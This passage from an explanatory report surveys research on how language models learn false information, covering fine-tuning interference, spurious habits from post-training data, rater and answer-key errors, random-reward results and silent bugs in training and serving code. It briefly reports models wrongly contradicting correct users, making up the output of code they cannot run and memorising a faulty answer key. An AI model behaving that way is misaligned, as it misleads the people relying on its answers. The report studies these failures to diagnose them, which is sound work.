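A model that has no information about where a person was born can still predict sensibly by spreading its probability over the possible cities. If 100 cities are equally common birthplaces, spreading it evenly gives a loss of ln 100, or about 4.6. Putting 90% on a random city and dividing the rest equally among the other 99 raises the average loss to about 6.8.

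In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) used this comparison to find when overconfidence begins. They trained a small, 44-million-parameter transformer from scratch on biographies of invented people and regularly tested it on people who were not in the training data. At first the model learned only how common each birthplace or employer was. When it later began to learn facts about individuals, its loss on the unseen people rose above that of a model with no knowledge. It had started to make confident, wrong predictions about them, though these were less confident than its predictions about people in the training data.

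In this experiment, the overconfidence arose during ordinary learning, before any fine-tuning. Fine-tuning the model on new people then damaged what it already knew. Within the first few hundred steps, its performance on the original people collapsed, while it had learned very little about the new ones. The more new people there were, the worse the collapse. Mixing the old biographies back in helped the model recover but didn't prevent the initial drop. Fine-tuning on some of the original people caused no such loss.

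The damage seems to be in the feed-forward layers, the parts of a transformer that link a name to the facts stored about it. The model's attention patterns, which determine the earlier tokens it draws on, barely changed. Zucchet and colleagues also reproduced the main results in a tiny network without attention.

### How a new fact spoils an old one

*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) repeated the 2024 experiment on newer Qwen and Llama models. When the fine-tuning data contained 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, accuracy on other facts that the model had known well peaked at 93% and then fell by about 15 percentage points. Without the unknown facts, it stayed at about 96%.

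They then tested three explanations. The model might have learned a habit of answering whether or not it had learned the answer, it might have run out of capacity, or new facts might have interfered with similar old ones. To separate these, they taught a model thousands of invented places and the country each belonged to. Some places had names built from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, while others had random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee".

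Learning a million invented place-like names lowered a model's accuracy on real places by up to 39 points, while learning a million random codes lowered it by at most 4. Limited capacity should have caused similar losses in both cases, and so should a habit of answering, which the model practised equally in both. In a test with 10,000 facts and two intermediate kinds of name, the loss rose steadily with the similarity between the model's internal representations of the invented and real places.

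| Kind of invented name | Similarity to real cities before fine-tuning | Accuracy lost on real places (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random code | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Place-like name with two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| Place-like name with one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Place-like name | 0.71 | 10.3 |

Kaplan and colleagues explain this by treating the model's memory as a table that links each name to an answer, in which similar names share some of the same space. If the model learns that Bergadena is in Greece, then approximately

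change in Greece's score for Milan = push towards Greece × overlap between Bergadena and Milan

Each such change is tiny, but after thousands of them, Greece's score for Milan may exceed Italy's, and the model gives a false answer about a city that the fine-tuning set never mentioned.

Interference explains the results for place names well. How it would explain Gekhman and colleagues' finding that errors spread from places to founders is less clear, so a habit of answering may still contribute.

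The researchers also reduced the damage by penalising the model when its predictions moved away from those of a copy saved early in fine-tuning. The loss on well-known facts fell from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned the new facts. Penalising changes to the weights instead was much less effective.

The problem was smaller with Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and answers. After ordinary fine-tuning on 15,000 of its examples, one small model's accuracy on known facts was 2.6 points lower.

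### A correct sum that the model rejects

When someone asks Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, "Is 5+8=13?", it replies that this is incorrect, then gives the correct answer as 5+8=13. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), some of whom work at Anthropic, treat this as a habit the model picked up by accident. Developers assemble post-training data from separate collections, each meant to teach one behaviour, such as writing code or correcting a mistaken user. If the questions in a collection happen to share a phrasing, the model may learn to respond to that phrasing instead of to what makes the behaviour appropriate.

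The researchers asked Haiku whether 2+5=7 in dozens of wordings, 20 times each. It always rejected the sum when they asked "Is 2+5=7?" or "Is it correct that 2+5=7?" but never when they asked "Is it true that 2+5=7?" or "Is two+five=seven?". They found no clear rule for which wordings made Haiku reject the sum.

They built a search program called SURF to find faults like this. A user gives it a description of the fault, such as wrongly contradicting someone, and a list of features a prompt might have, such as being in Russian. In each round, a language model writes about 360 prompts that combine up to five features each, and the model under test answers them. Another language model scores the answers from 0 to 100 for how badly they show the fault. SURF keeps the worst cases and uses their features more often in the next round.

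For each model, the researchers counted wrongful rebuttals, cases where the model contradicted a user who was right, among 75 outputs of the search. The rate was 85% for Tülu 3 (an open model from the research institute Ai2), 52% for Haiku 4.5, 39% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 23% for GPT-5.1, 13% for Grok 4.1 mini, 12% for Gemini 3 and 9% for Claude Opus 4.5.

SURF keeps the prompts that work best, so these percentages show how easily it found the fault in each model, not how often the models make such mistakes in ordinary use. But when the researchers reworded the best prompts and sampled many answers, the models still failed tens of percent of the time in most tests. Failures became much rarer when the researchers added Anthropic's published system prompts, the standing instructions that come before a user's conversation.

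### Tracing the habit to its examples

Anthropic hasn't published Haiku's training data, so outsiders can't check which examples taught it to reject sums. Ai2 has released all of Tülu 3's, and Murray and colleagues used a second program, TURF, to trace that model's faults:

1. A language model lists features of the faulty reply and picks out those most responsible for the fault.
2. TURF finds the 1,000 features of training replies that match most closely.
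3. It counts which features keep recurring in the questions that came before those replies.
4. If the user's question shares a common one, TURF reports it as the likely trigger.

One collection of about 11,000 examples taught Tülu 3 to push back against users. About 250 of them corrected questions about inventions that had false premises, such as "When did James Watt invent the airplane?" Tülu 3 learned to reject true premises too, and denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod.

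A match in the data is only a correlation, so the researchers trained new versions of the model with different numbers of these examples. Versions trained on fewer of them denied fewer true inventions. Adding examples that answered true questions in the same format also reduced these denials. Every version still rejected over 90% of the false inventions. Leaving out the rest of the collection also reduced wrongful denials, so other examples of disagreement had contributed. These tests did not include the later reinforcement learning, but they are much better evidence of a cause than the match alone.

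Tülu 3 also sometimes says that Ai2 made other companies' models, including Claude. Only 220 of its roughly 940,000 fine-tuning examples teach the model who made it. All 220 are true, but the model learned from them to name Ai2 when asked about the makers of AI models in general. Adding such examples is the usual remedy for a model that names the wrong developer, but it can also lead the model to credit its own developer with other companies' models.

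Tülu 3 also learned to make up the output of a program it can't run. In one collection of mathematics training data, 23% of the questions used LaTeX, a code for typesetting formulas, compared with 0.07% in the other mathematics collections. Most of the answers in that collection used a Python program called SymPy. When the researchers added LaTeX to ordinary problems, the model used SymPy 50% more often and made up the program's output, which was often wrong.

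Later training on mathematics with automatic grading didn't remove this habit. Reinforcement learning made some other habits stronger and some weaker, and Murray and colleagues couldn't predict which. The habits they measured also appeared in the larger versions of Tülu 3, which have 70 billion and 405 billion parameters.

### Grammar as a trigger

In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model can learn to rely on grammar alone. They fine-tuned OLMo 2 models with 1 billion to 13 billion parameters on 21,606 examples. All the examples about one kind of fact, such as the country a place is in, used the same sequence of parts of speech. They then changed the words but kept the sequence, so "Where is Paris located?" might become "Where is Paris undefined?" or "Quickly sit Paris clouded?".

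The largest model gave the expected answer 94% of the time with the training wording. It still gave that answer 93% of the time when key words were replaced by their opposites. Its accuracy fell to 40% with the sentence pattern of another kind of fact.

Zewe writes in the MIT News article *Researchers discover a shortcoming that makes LLMs less reliable* that models often gave the correct answer even to complete nonsense. The paper's figures only partly support this, since the models gave the expected answer 13% to 24% of the time when random words replaced the originals.

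The set-up also encouraged the models to rely on grammar. To avoid giving away the subject, Shaib and colleagues used vague sentences in which one thing was associated with another, so grammar was one of the few clues to whether the model should name a country or a genre. In ordinary training data, a word like "located" is a better clue. The researchers found similar drops in some cases when they tested GPT-4o and Llama 4, but they call these results speculative because they can't confirm what those models were trained on.

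### A false belief or a misapplied habit?

If believing a claim means using it consistently, Haiku doesn't believe that 5+8 is something other than 13. It gives the right total in the same reply as the error, and changing a word or two in the question can remove the error. By the same standard, the OLMo 2 models hadn't learned anything false about Paris. They gave a true fact in reply to a question that didn't ask for it.

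Other cases are harder to classify. If Tülu 3 denies that Franklin invented the lightning rod but names him when a user asks who did, it is misapplying a habit. If it also leaves him out of a history of electricity, it has learned a falsehood. Its claim that Ai2 made Claude could likewise be a misapplied habit or a learned falsehood.

The effect is the same either way for someone who trusts the first word of Haiku's reply, but the difference matters for repairs. A developer who finds a learned falsehood can look for documents that state it. That search would miss the fault in Tülu 3's 250 examples about inventions, which were all correct but didn't include enough true questions in the same format.

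### Raters who reward confidence

In reinforcement learning, a model can learn a falsehood that no one wrote down for it if it occasionally produces the false answer and gets a good score. Human raters often can't check every claim, and some may prefer an answer that sounds confident.

Even a mild preference of this kind can have a large effect. Developers often ask people to choose between two answers and then train a reward model to predict their choices. In the usual formula, where r is the score that the reward model gives an answer,

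P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

Suppose raters choose a confident wrong answer over a cautious right one in 60% of comparisons. The reward model then scores the wrong answer higher by ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41. The language model next trains to raise its score, with a penalty β for moving away from its starting point. If this training runs all the way to its theoretical optimum, then

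new odds = old odds × exp(difference in score / β)

With β at 0.1, the odds of the wrong answer rise by a factor of about 58. A model that gave the wrong answer 10% of the time at the start would end up giving it about 86% of the time, although only 60% of the raters' choices had favoured it. Reinforcement learning can thus exaggerate proportions in the data that pretraining, at its best, would copy.

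These numbers are only an illustration. Training usually stops short of the optimum, and raters who know the subject or have time to look things up may prefer the right answer. (A scoring rule that gives no credit for admitting ignorance can also encourage false answers, even if every grade is accurate.)

### Wrong answer keys

In mathematics, a program can replace the rater by comparing the model's final answer with an answer key. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) deliberately changed some of the answers in the key to the wrong answers the model gave most often.

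Qwen models tolerated up to 70% wrong answers in mathematics and science, but their performance on problems about graphs (networks of points and lines) declined at 50%. Llama's performance also declined at 50%. In mathematics, Llama's score on the training problems rose almost equally fast whatever the share of wrong answers, a sign that it was memorising the answer key instead of learning to solve the problems. A rising training score is therefore poor evidence that the answer key is right.

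Some developers train models without an answer key. They have the model answer each question several times and treat the most common answer as correct. Random errors mostly cancel out, but a mistake the model makes consistently gets treated as correct. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) reports that models trained this way improved at first and then rapidly got worse. Before the decline, the majority answers had become less and less accurate, because each round of training reinforced errors from the previous round. When the researchers excluded the wrong majority answers from training, performance stayed stable, so those answers were probably the main cause.

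### Random rewards that seemed to work

One well-known result appears to show that the accuracy of feedback hardly matters. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, regardless of whether its answers were right. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty graders, the model's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, still rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards.

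Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse with random rewards, and the gains largely disappeared on problems from AIME 2025, a newer competition.

One explanation is that Qwen's training data included the test. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. If the model had memorised much of the test, almost any training that made it recall that material would raise its score. On a test that was not in its training data, only correct rewards produced stable gains.

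Shao and colleagues instead attributed the gains from random rewards to clipping, a common safeguard that limits how far one update can change a token's probability. The limit is relative, often about 20%, so a token at 1% can rise only to 1.2%, but a token at 90% can rise to 100% without reaching the limit. If they are right, random rewards tend to strengthen whatever the model already preferred. For Qwen, this included solving problems in the style of computer code, which worked well. Later researchers calculated that this bias is too small to explain the gains. They also found gains in some models outside the Qwen family, which they attributed to the strength of the starting model.

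The wording of the prompt also affects scores. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) points out that Qwen's mathematics models are very sensitive to prompt format, and that leaving out the usual instruction to put the final answer in a box can change their starting score considerably. A model that starts low for this reason can gain many points without getting better at mathematics.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) gave an OLMo 2 model random rewards for its replies to strings of random tokens. The results differed sharply depending on whether the prompt also told the model to solve a mathematics problem and show its reasoning. That instruction can bring out useful behaviour, which some of the random rewards then reinforce.

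The question is still open, but none of these explanations implies that a wrong answer key is harmless. The errors in a faulty key can be consistent with one another, unlike those from a coin toss. The experiments also measured skill at mathematics, where a model can work out the right answer. If a grader rewards the wrong year for a bridge's opening, the model cannot work out the right year and has only its memory of that year to counter the reward.

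## Which mistakes in code and configuration give a model false information?

A model can end up with false information even if every document and grade is correct, because the developers' code for preparing the text, training the model or running it can contain mistakes. The effect of a mistake depends mostly on which of these jobs the code does.

| Where the mistake is | Example | Usual effect | How long it lasts |
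|---|---|---|---|
| Code that prepares the training text | A program labels pounds as kilograms | The model can learn specific false claims | Until someone retrains or edits the model |
| Code that does the training calculation | A program computes wrong gradients | The model gets worse in general | Until someone retrains the model |
| Software and settings that run the finished model | The prompt gives the wrong date | Some answers are wrong, but the weights don't change | Until someone corrects the software or setting |

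Many of these mistakes are silent bugs, which give wrong results without a crash or an error message. *Towards Understanding Bugs in Distributed Training and Inference Frameworks for Large Language Models* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) examined 308 resolved bugs in DeepSpeed, Megatron-LM and Colossal-AI, three widely used collections of code for training and running large models. The three most common symptoms included crashes, which engineers notice quickly, and "incorrect functionality", where the program seems to run normally but produces the wrong output. In one case, Colossal-AI's data loader kept loading identical prompts instead of moving on to new ones.

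Engineers have linked few documented bugs to a specific falsehood. Bug reports usually record a wrong gradient or a lower test score, but not what the model gets wrong about the world. Any such link is therefore usually an inference from how the code works.

### Two bugs in one table

Suppose a developer has an alphabetical table of animals with their weights in pounds, and a program turns each row into a question with an answer in kilograms. If the program shifts the answers down one row when joining them to the questions, each animal gets the weight of the animal above it. If the program doesn't convert the units, it prints the number of pounds followed by the word "kilograms".

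| Animal | Weight in the source | Correct answer | Answers shifted down one row | Pounds read as kilograms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox | 13 lb | 6 kg | none | 13 kg |
| Horse | 1,100 lb | 500 kg | 6 kg | 1,100 kg |
| Lion | 420 lb | 190 kg | 500 kg | 420 kg |
| Wolf | 88 lb | 40 kg | 190 kg | 88 kg |

The shifted answers follow no rule, so a model would have to memorise each one. For familiar animals, it would have to do this despite having seen many correct statements in pretraining. For an animal outside the table, it could learn only which weights are common. This bug might therefore teach the model some specific falsehoods and a tendency to guess.

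The unit bug makes every answer about 2.2 times the correct value. Because the error is consistent, a model can learn it as a single rule. The model might then apply the rule to animals that weren't in the table and say that a 300 kg bear weighs 660 kg.

The unit bug is also harder to notice. If the answers are spread evenly over 1,000 different weights and an animal's name gives no information about its answer, the average loss on animals held back from training can't fall below ln 1,000, or about 6.9, so a developer would see that something was wrong. With the unit bug, the test answers contain the same mistake as the training answers, so the loss falls as it would with correct data. Someone reading the examples would notice a 6 kg horse but might accept an 88 kg wolf.

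The order of the table matters too. If the developer had sorted it from lightest to heaviest, the row shift would give each animal the weight of the next lighter one. Every answer would then be too low, a pattern a model could learn. In a table of thousands of animals, most answers would still look about right.

### Missing instructions

Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* describes a bug in code that prepared training text when the company was fine-tuning SmolLM3, an open model with 3 billion parameters. Some training conversations had a system prompt that gave the assistant a character, such as a vampire who works in technology, and the assistant's replies fitted that character.

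A bug in the processing code deleted these instructions from every example. The software then replaced them with the default system prompt, which described a helpful assistant named SmolLM. The replies stayed the same, so the model trained on conversations in which an ordinary assistant talked like a vampire without being told to.

The resulting model ignored characters assigned in the system prompt and tended to switch character at random mid-conversation. Its test scores looked fine, and they didn't change when the team fixed the bug. The team discovered the problem only by chatting with the model and asking it to talk like a pirate.

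The bug that taught the model a bad habit here could also teach it false claims. Suppose the assistant in a training conversation was instructed to answer as a medieval doctor, and it replied that bad air causes the plague. With the instruction missing, the example would teach the model to give that answer to anyone who asked.

### Documents cut in two

Developers usually train a model on sequences of a fixed length, such as 2,048 tokens. The simplest way to make them is to join all the documents end to end and cut the result every 2,048 tokens. This wastes no space, but many of the cuts fall in the middle of a document.

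*Fewer Truncations Improve Language Modeling* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an article about an earthquake that struck on a Monday morning. A cut separates the start of the article from its summary, which mentions Monday morning, so the model has to predict "Monday" from text that doesn't give the day. The summary is true, but examples like this train the model to supply details that the text in front of it doesn't support.

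Splitting a document across sequences can also remove a fact. If the name of a conference falls in one sequence and its location in the next, the model can't learn from that document where the conference took place.

Ding and colleagues used a simple mathematical case to show that cutting sequences can do harm even with unlimited data. Each sequence begins with a 0 or a 1, chosen at random, and every later token copies that first token with a fixed probability, say 0.9. A model trained on whole sequences learns that later tokens copy the first one. If a sequence starts with 1, the model gives the next token a 0.9 probability of also being 1.

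Now suppose that a cut always separates the first token from the rest. A model trained on the remaining pieces learns to treat every token as an imperfect copy of something it can't observe. If a whole sequence starts with 1, this model calculates the probability that the next token is 1 as

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

The first product is the probability that the hidden token is 1 and the next token copies it, and the second is the probability that the hidden token is 0 and the next token differs from it. The model gives the opening token too little weight, and its expected loss on the next token is 0.350 instead of 0.325. The gap shrinks as later copies make up for the missing original.

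Ding and colleagues avoided unnecessary cuts by fitting whole documents together into sequences and cutting only the documents that were longer than a sequence. Their method, Best-fit Packing, increased the number of sequences by less than 0.01%. They compared it with ordinary cutting by training models with 13 billion parameters on text and models with 7 billion parameters on code.

The clearest results came from the code models, because a program can check whether generated code uses an undefined name. The share of generated programs with this error fell from 5.10% to 2.41% on one set of programming problems, and from 9.52% to 3.97% on another. The paper's abstract reports the second drop as a 58.3% reduction in hallucination.

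However, Ding and colleagues use "hallucination" to mean output that contradicts the prompt or that the prompt can't support, so their figure doesn't measure false facts stored in the weights. They tested recall of stored facts with TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. The model with 2,048-token sequences scored 57.0% with ordinary cutting and 57.2% with whole documents, a difference that could easily be chance.

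The same model improved from 43.9% to 46.7% on ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult science questions. Ding and colleagues suggest that cuts do more harm to the learning of rare facts, because few other documents repeat what a cut removes. The questions and answers in ARC-Challenge appear together less often than those in the easier version of the test, on which the model didn't improve. But the gain on ARC-Challenge shrank to 1.2 points with sequences of 8,192 tokens, so the evidence for this explanation is weak.

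Best-fit Packing also stopped the model from using one document to predict another in the same sequence, which could explain some of its benefits. To separate the two changes, Ding and colleagues trained another text model that kept documents separate in this way but still cut them as usual. In tests of whether a model follows the text in its prompt, the average score was 40.6% with neither change, 42.4% with documents kept separate, and 46.3% with both changes. Most of the gain therefore came from avoiding cuts. They didn't repeat this comparison for the code models, so it isn't clear how much of the 58.3% comes from each change.

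### Unrelated documents in one sequence

Attention lets a model draw on earlier tokens, including those from other documents in the same sequence unless developers block this. If a sequence contains a recipe followed by the history of a bridge, the model can draw on the recipe when it predicts the year the bridge opened.

Zhao, Qu and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of attention across documents in *Analysing The Impact of Sequence Composition on Language Model Pre-Training*. They trained models of 1.3 billion parameters on the same 150 billion tokens, either allowing this attention or blocking it, and then had the models answer general-knowledge questions from memory.

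| How the researchers arranged the documents | Correct, 2,048-token sequences | Correct, 8,192-token sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Random documents together, attention allowed | 10.3% | 8.0% |
| Similar documents together, attention allowed | 11.3% | 8.2% |
| Attention across documents blocked | 11.6% | 11.0% |

Blocking attention made training about 4% slower. Zhao and colleagues attribute the better scores to the removal of distracting text. With that text present, a model probably learns less from each document and has to guess more often. Their experiment doesn't suggest that it mixes up facts from neighbouring documents, for example by giving the bridge a year from the recipe.

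Many training programs deliberately allow attention across documents, and this isn't always a bad choice. *KORMo* (2025), which describes the training of a Korean and English model, reports an average test score of 44.5% with this attention blocked and 43.4% without blocking. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) also found that blocking worked best for ordinary training, but that attention across documents helped when the documents were related.

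### Learning the user's mistakes

A fine-tuning example often contains both a user's question and the assistant's reply. Developers normally want the model to learn to predict only the reply, so the training program uses loss masking, which leaves the user's words out of the loss. The model can still use the question to predict the reply.

Suppose a user says that Sydney is the capital of Australia and asks which embassies are there, and the assistant corrects the mistake. With the right mask, the model trains only on the assistant's correction. If the program applies the loss to the whole conversation, the model also trains to predict the user's false claim, and gets the same large push towards "Sydney" as it would from that sentence in the corpus. If the program reverses the mask, the model trains on the false claim instead of the correction.

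Training on the user's words seems to do little harm to general performance. Hugging Face found that masking them improved most test scores by only a few points. The biggest improvement was on a test of following instructions, possibly because the model became less likely to repeat the prompt.

These tests didn't check whether the model had adopted users' false claims. A model could learn that users often say Sydney is the capital of Australia without saying so itself, because the conversation marks who is speaking. A test of this would need to train two models on conversations with the same false claims in the users' messages, mask those messages for only one model, and then ask both about the claims.

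### Tokens with little training or the wrong meaning

Developers choose a model's vocabulary of tokens before training, sometimes using different text from the training corpus. A username that appears thousands of times in the text used to build the vocabulary may get its own token. If the developers later remove the pages with that username from the corpus, the token will hardly ever appear in training.

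A model stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token and looks it up whenever the token appears in its input. If a token never appears in the corpus, training can't give its embedding a useful meaning. The token is also never the correct next token, so the loss formula only pushes its score down. If the token is a username, a user who types it gives the model an almost meaningless input, and the model may respond as if the user had typed something else. The answer about that name would be strange, but training wouldn't have taught the model any particular false claim about it.

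Changing the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, can also cause problems. Developers usually convert a corpus into token numbers once and store them. *pretraining llms* (2026), a set of training slides from Argonne National Laboratory, warns that the stored files become out of date unless developers keep using the same version of the tokenizer.

If a tokenizer update changed the meaning of most token numbers, the model's output would be gibberish and someone would notice. A small change could be worse, because it could turn a true statement into a specific falsehood. Suppose token 4,512 means "Canberra" when a developer prepares the corpus, but an update then swaps its number with the one for "Sydney". The model learns from correct sentences to predict token 4,512 after "The capital of Australia is", and the updated tokenizer displays it as "Sydney".

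### Errors in the training calculation

Large models don't fit on one chip, so developers divide the calculation among many. The chips have to exchange partial results at the right times and combine them correctly, and mistakes in this process can go unnoticed.

In *TTrace*, Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2025) built a tool to find silent bugs. It detected all 11 known bugs that they reproduced in NVIDIA's training software, including Megatron-LM, and found three new ones, which NVIDIA confirmed. Ten of the 14 bugs produced wrong gradients. The rest had effects such as a wrong loss or weights that never changed.

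TTrace compares the program that runs on many chips with a simpler version that runs on one:

1. It gives both versions the same starting weights and the same data, and runs a single training step.
2. It compares the numbers that each version calculates at every stage of the model.
3. It reports any stage where the difference is too large to come from rounding.

Even two correct versions give slightly different results, because computers round numbers and the versions do their sums in different orders. To estimate how large these differences should be, TTrace runs the single-chip version twice, making tiny random changes to the input the second time. The bugs that Jiang and colleagues examined closely caused errors about 100 times the size of ordinary rounding errors.

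Engineers more often look for such bugs by comparing loss curves. In one case, a bug made the model look up the wrong embeddings for some words, which had an effect similar to changing the words in the training text. The loss curves took more than 4,000 training steps, or over six hours, to show a 3% difference, while TTrace found the bug in 54 seconds.

But Jiang and colleagues didn't report any false facts that a model had learned from these bugs, and there is little reason to expect many. A wrong gradient usually affects every sentence that passes through the faulty code, whatever its subject. A model that learns less from all its text will know less and will probably guess more often, so a calculation bug can increase the number of false answers even if the model learns no specific false claim from it.

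TTrace also can't detect mistakes in the training text. If a program has written pounds as kilograms, both versions process the same wrong numbers, so their results match.

Hugging Face found a calculation bug in SmolLM3 after training the model on about a trillion tokens. The loss was falling normally, but the model scored worse on tests than an older, smaller model had at the same point in training. The team suspected the code that split each layer between two chips, because the smaller model had fit on one chip. They trained another small model with and without the split, and the split version did worse.

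The cause was that both chips had set their random starting weights using the same seed, the number that determines which random values a program generates, instead of different ones. The two parts of the model therefore started with related weights, and the model learned less efficiently. The team fixed the code and restarted training from the beginning, because the faulty run would probably have produced a model no better than the old one at almost twice the cost.

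### Short examples that counted too much

Another calculation bug affected many people fine-tuning models in 2024. It involved gradient accumulation, a way to train on large batches with limited memory. Hugging Face's *Gradient accumulation* explains that a program can, for example, process four groups of eight examples, add up the gradients and adjust the weights once, as if it had processed all 32 together.

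The two methods should give the same result, but the software calculated the average loss for each group and then averaged those averages. This is wrong if the groups contain different numbers of tokens. Suppose one group has 10 tokens with an average loss of 3, and another has 90 tokens with an average loss of 1. Then

correct average = (10 × 3 + 90 × 1) / 100 = 1.2

average of the averages = (3 + 1) / 2 = 2

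In the faulty calculation, each token in the short group counts nine times as much as each token in the long one.

Unsloth, which makes fine-tuning software, says that one developer noticed the problem in 2021 and another rediscovered it in October 2024. Hugging Face's *Fixing Gradient Accumulation* (2024) confirms that the fault had been in its widely used Transformers library "for some time". Its correction is to add up the loss over all the tokens and divide once by their total number. *PyTorch, Gradient Accumulation, and the dreaded lack of reproducability* (muellerzr, 2024), a post by a Transformers developer, says that Unsloth's report showed serious problems in most training frameworks.

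None of these accounts links the bug to a false fact that a model learned, but the bug could affect which facts a model learns. If a training set has short answers that repeat a popular misconception and long ones that correct it, the bug gives the misconception more weight than its share of the tokens.

A single error in training code can also affect several models. In a risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had exposed the model's private reasoning, in about 8% of training episodes, to the code that calculated its rewards. Anthropic also disclosed that the same error had affected two earlier models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and had gone unnoticed.

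### The right weights with the wrong prompt

A trained model can give false answers because of the text that its software adds to the user's question. A chat model receives a conversation as one long string, with special markers that show who is speaking. The rules for writing this string are called a chat template, which varies between models. For example, the template for Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, puts the standing instructions inside the user's first message, while many other templates have a separate place for them.

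If the software uses the wrong chat template, the model receives text in a format that wasn't in its fine-tuning data. It may miss an instruction, continue the user's message instead of answering it, or give a worse answer. The wrong template doesn't change the weights, so correcting it restores the model's normal behaviour.

Templates can also add false statements directly. The one for SmolLM3 includes the model's name, its developer, its knowledge cutoff date and today's date. If a company fine-tunes SmolLM3 and forgets to change the template, the new model will probably give its name as SmolLM, even if the fine-tuning examples gave it another name. If someone enters today's date by hand and never updates it, the model will calculate people's ages and the time left before a deadline from the wrong date.

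Users often can't see the system prompt, so they may mistake these errors for something the model learned. A developer can check by correcting the line in the prompt and asking again. The SmolLM3 bug that deleted characters from system prompts was harder to repair because it happened during training, and correcting the code didn't undo what the model had already learned from the damaged examples.

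### Faults in the software that runs the model

The software can also miscalculate after building the right prompt. *EKKA* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied 70 resolved silent errors in vLLM and SGLang, two popular programs for running language models, and divided the causes into four types.

| Cause | Share |
|---|---|
| The program's general code, such as the code that schedules requests | 30.6% |
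| The code or settings for a particular model, including wrong chat templates | 25.5% |
| The low-level code that runs on the chips | 24.5% |
| Rounding errors that grew too large | 19.4% |

(These percentages don't correspond to whole numbers out of 70, so the researchers probably counted some errors under more than one cause.)

Some faults produced obvious nonsense or endless repetition. The most common symptom, at 43.8%, was text that looked reasonable but scored lower on standard tests. Users would struggle to notice this kind of fault, because each wrong answer looks like an ordinary mistake.

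In one example, a Gemma 3 model answered a question about the cost of a food order. With the reference software, it correctly added $15, $3 and $2 to get $20 for the food, then added the delivery fee and tip to get $29. With vLLM, it calculated the three prices correctly but added them as 15 + 15 + 15 = 45, and gave a total of $100. The fault also reduced the model's accuracy on a test of common sense by nearly 30%.

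vLLM was incorrectly handling the limit on how much recent text some of the model's layers should use. Developers spent months looking in the wrong places before they found this cause. The model's weights were fine, so searching the training data for bad arithmetic would not have helped.

EKKA, the tool that Gu and colleagues built, looks for such faults by running the same model in the suspect software and in a trusted reference version. It compares the results at each stage of the calculation using

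error ratio = (suspect result's distance from a high-precision result) / (reference result's distance from the same high-precision result)

The high-precision result comes from running the reference software with less rounding. A ratio near 1 means the suspect software's error is about what rounding would cause. If the ratio rises sharply at one stage and stays high, the fault is probably at that stage.

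On a set of real errors, EKKA identified the right cause on its first attempt 80% of the time, at an average cost of about $30 per case. It also diagnosed four new errors in vLLM and SGLang, all of which the developers confirmed. It needs a working reference version to compare against, and it is designed to find faults in the model's code and the low-level code on the chips. It could therefore miss a wrong date in a prompt given to both versions.

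## Why does the model's own confidence not reveal the error?

Engineers can find faults in serving software by comparing it with a trusted reference version. A user who doubts an answer usually has no such reference for the facts, so they may instead check the model's confidence, either by looking at the probabilities it gives to tokens or by asking the same question several times. Both methods are poor at exposing falsehoods the model has learned, although they are good at exposing guesses.

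### What the probability measures

Suppose 100 documents give the opening year of the bridge: 80 have copied the misprint 1913, and 20 have the correct year, 1931. A model that matches the corpus perfectly gives 1913 a probability of 0.8. This probability reflects how many documents agree, whatever the reason, so 80 copies of one misprint count as much as 80 dates that writers looked up separately.

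If a user asks the model for the year ten times, about eight of the answers will be 1913. Taking the most common answer doesn't help, because 1913 will get at least six of the ten about 97% of the time. Trusting the model only when two answers agree is even worse:

both answers are 1913: 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64

both answers are 1931: 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04

the answers differ: 0.32

The user keeps the 68% of pairs that agree, and 94% of those (0.64 / 0.68) are wrong. Without the check, 80% of the answers would have been wrong.

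The same check works well on guesses. If a model knows nothing about someone's birthday and spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates, two answers will match on average only once in 365 tries.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tried this check on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the peer-reviewed version of their 2025 paper. Each model answered each question twice, then judged whether its two answers were consistent. If it judged them consistent, it gave the first answer, and otherwise it declined. The paper reports the share of correct answers, and that share minus the share of wrong ones. The error rates below are the first figure minus the second.

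| Model | Correct, no check | Wrong, no check | Correct, with check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check removed about two-thirds of the errors for three of the models, so many of those errors were probably guesses. It removed only a third of Claude's, perhaps because Claude had already declined about a third of the questions, leaving fewer guesses to catch. The remaining errors could include learned falsehoods, repeated guesses, pairs that the model wrongly judged consistent, and mistakes in the answer key, and the experiment can't separate these.

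Good calibration wouldn't solve the problem either. A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so nine in ten of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are correct. Among 1,000 such answers, 100 are still wrong, and their stated confidence is the same as that of the 900 correct ones.

### Errors after training on a perfect corpus

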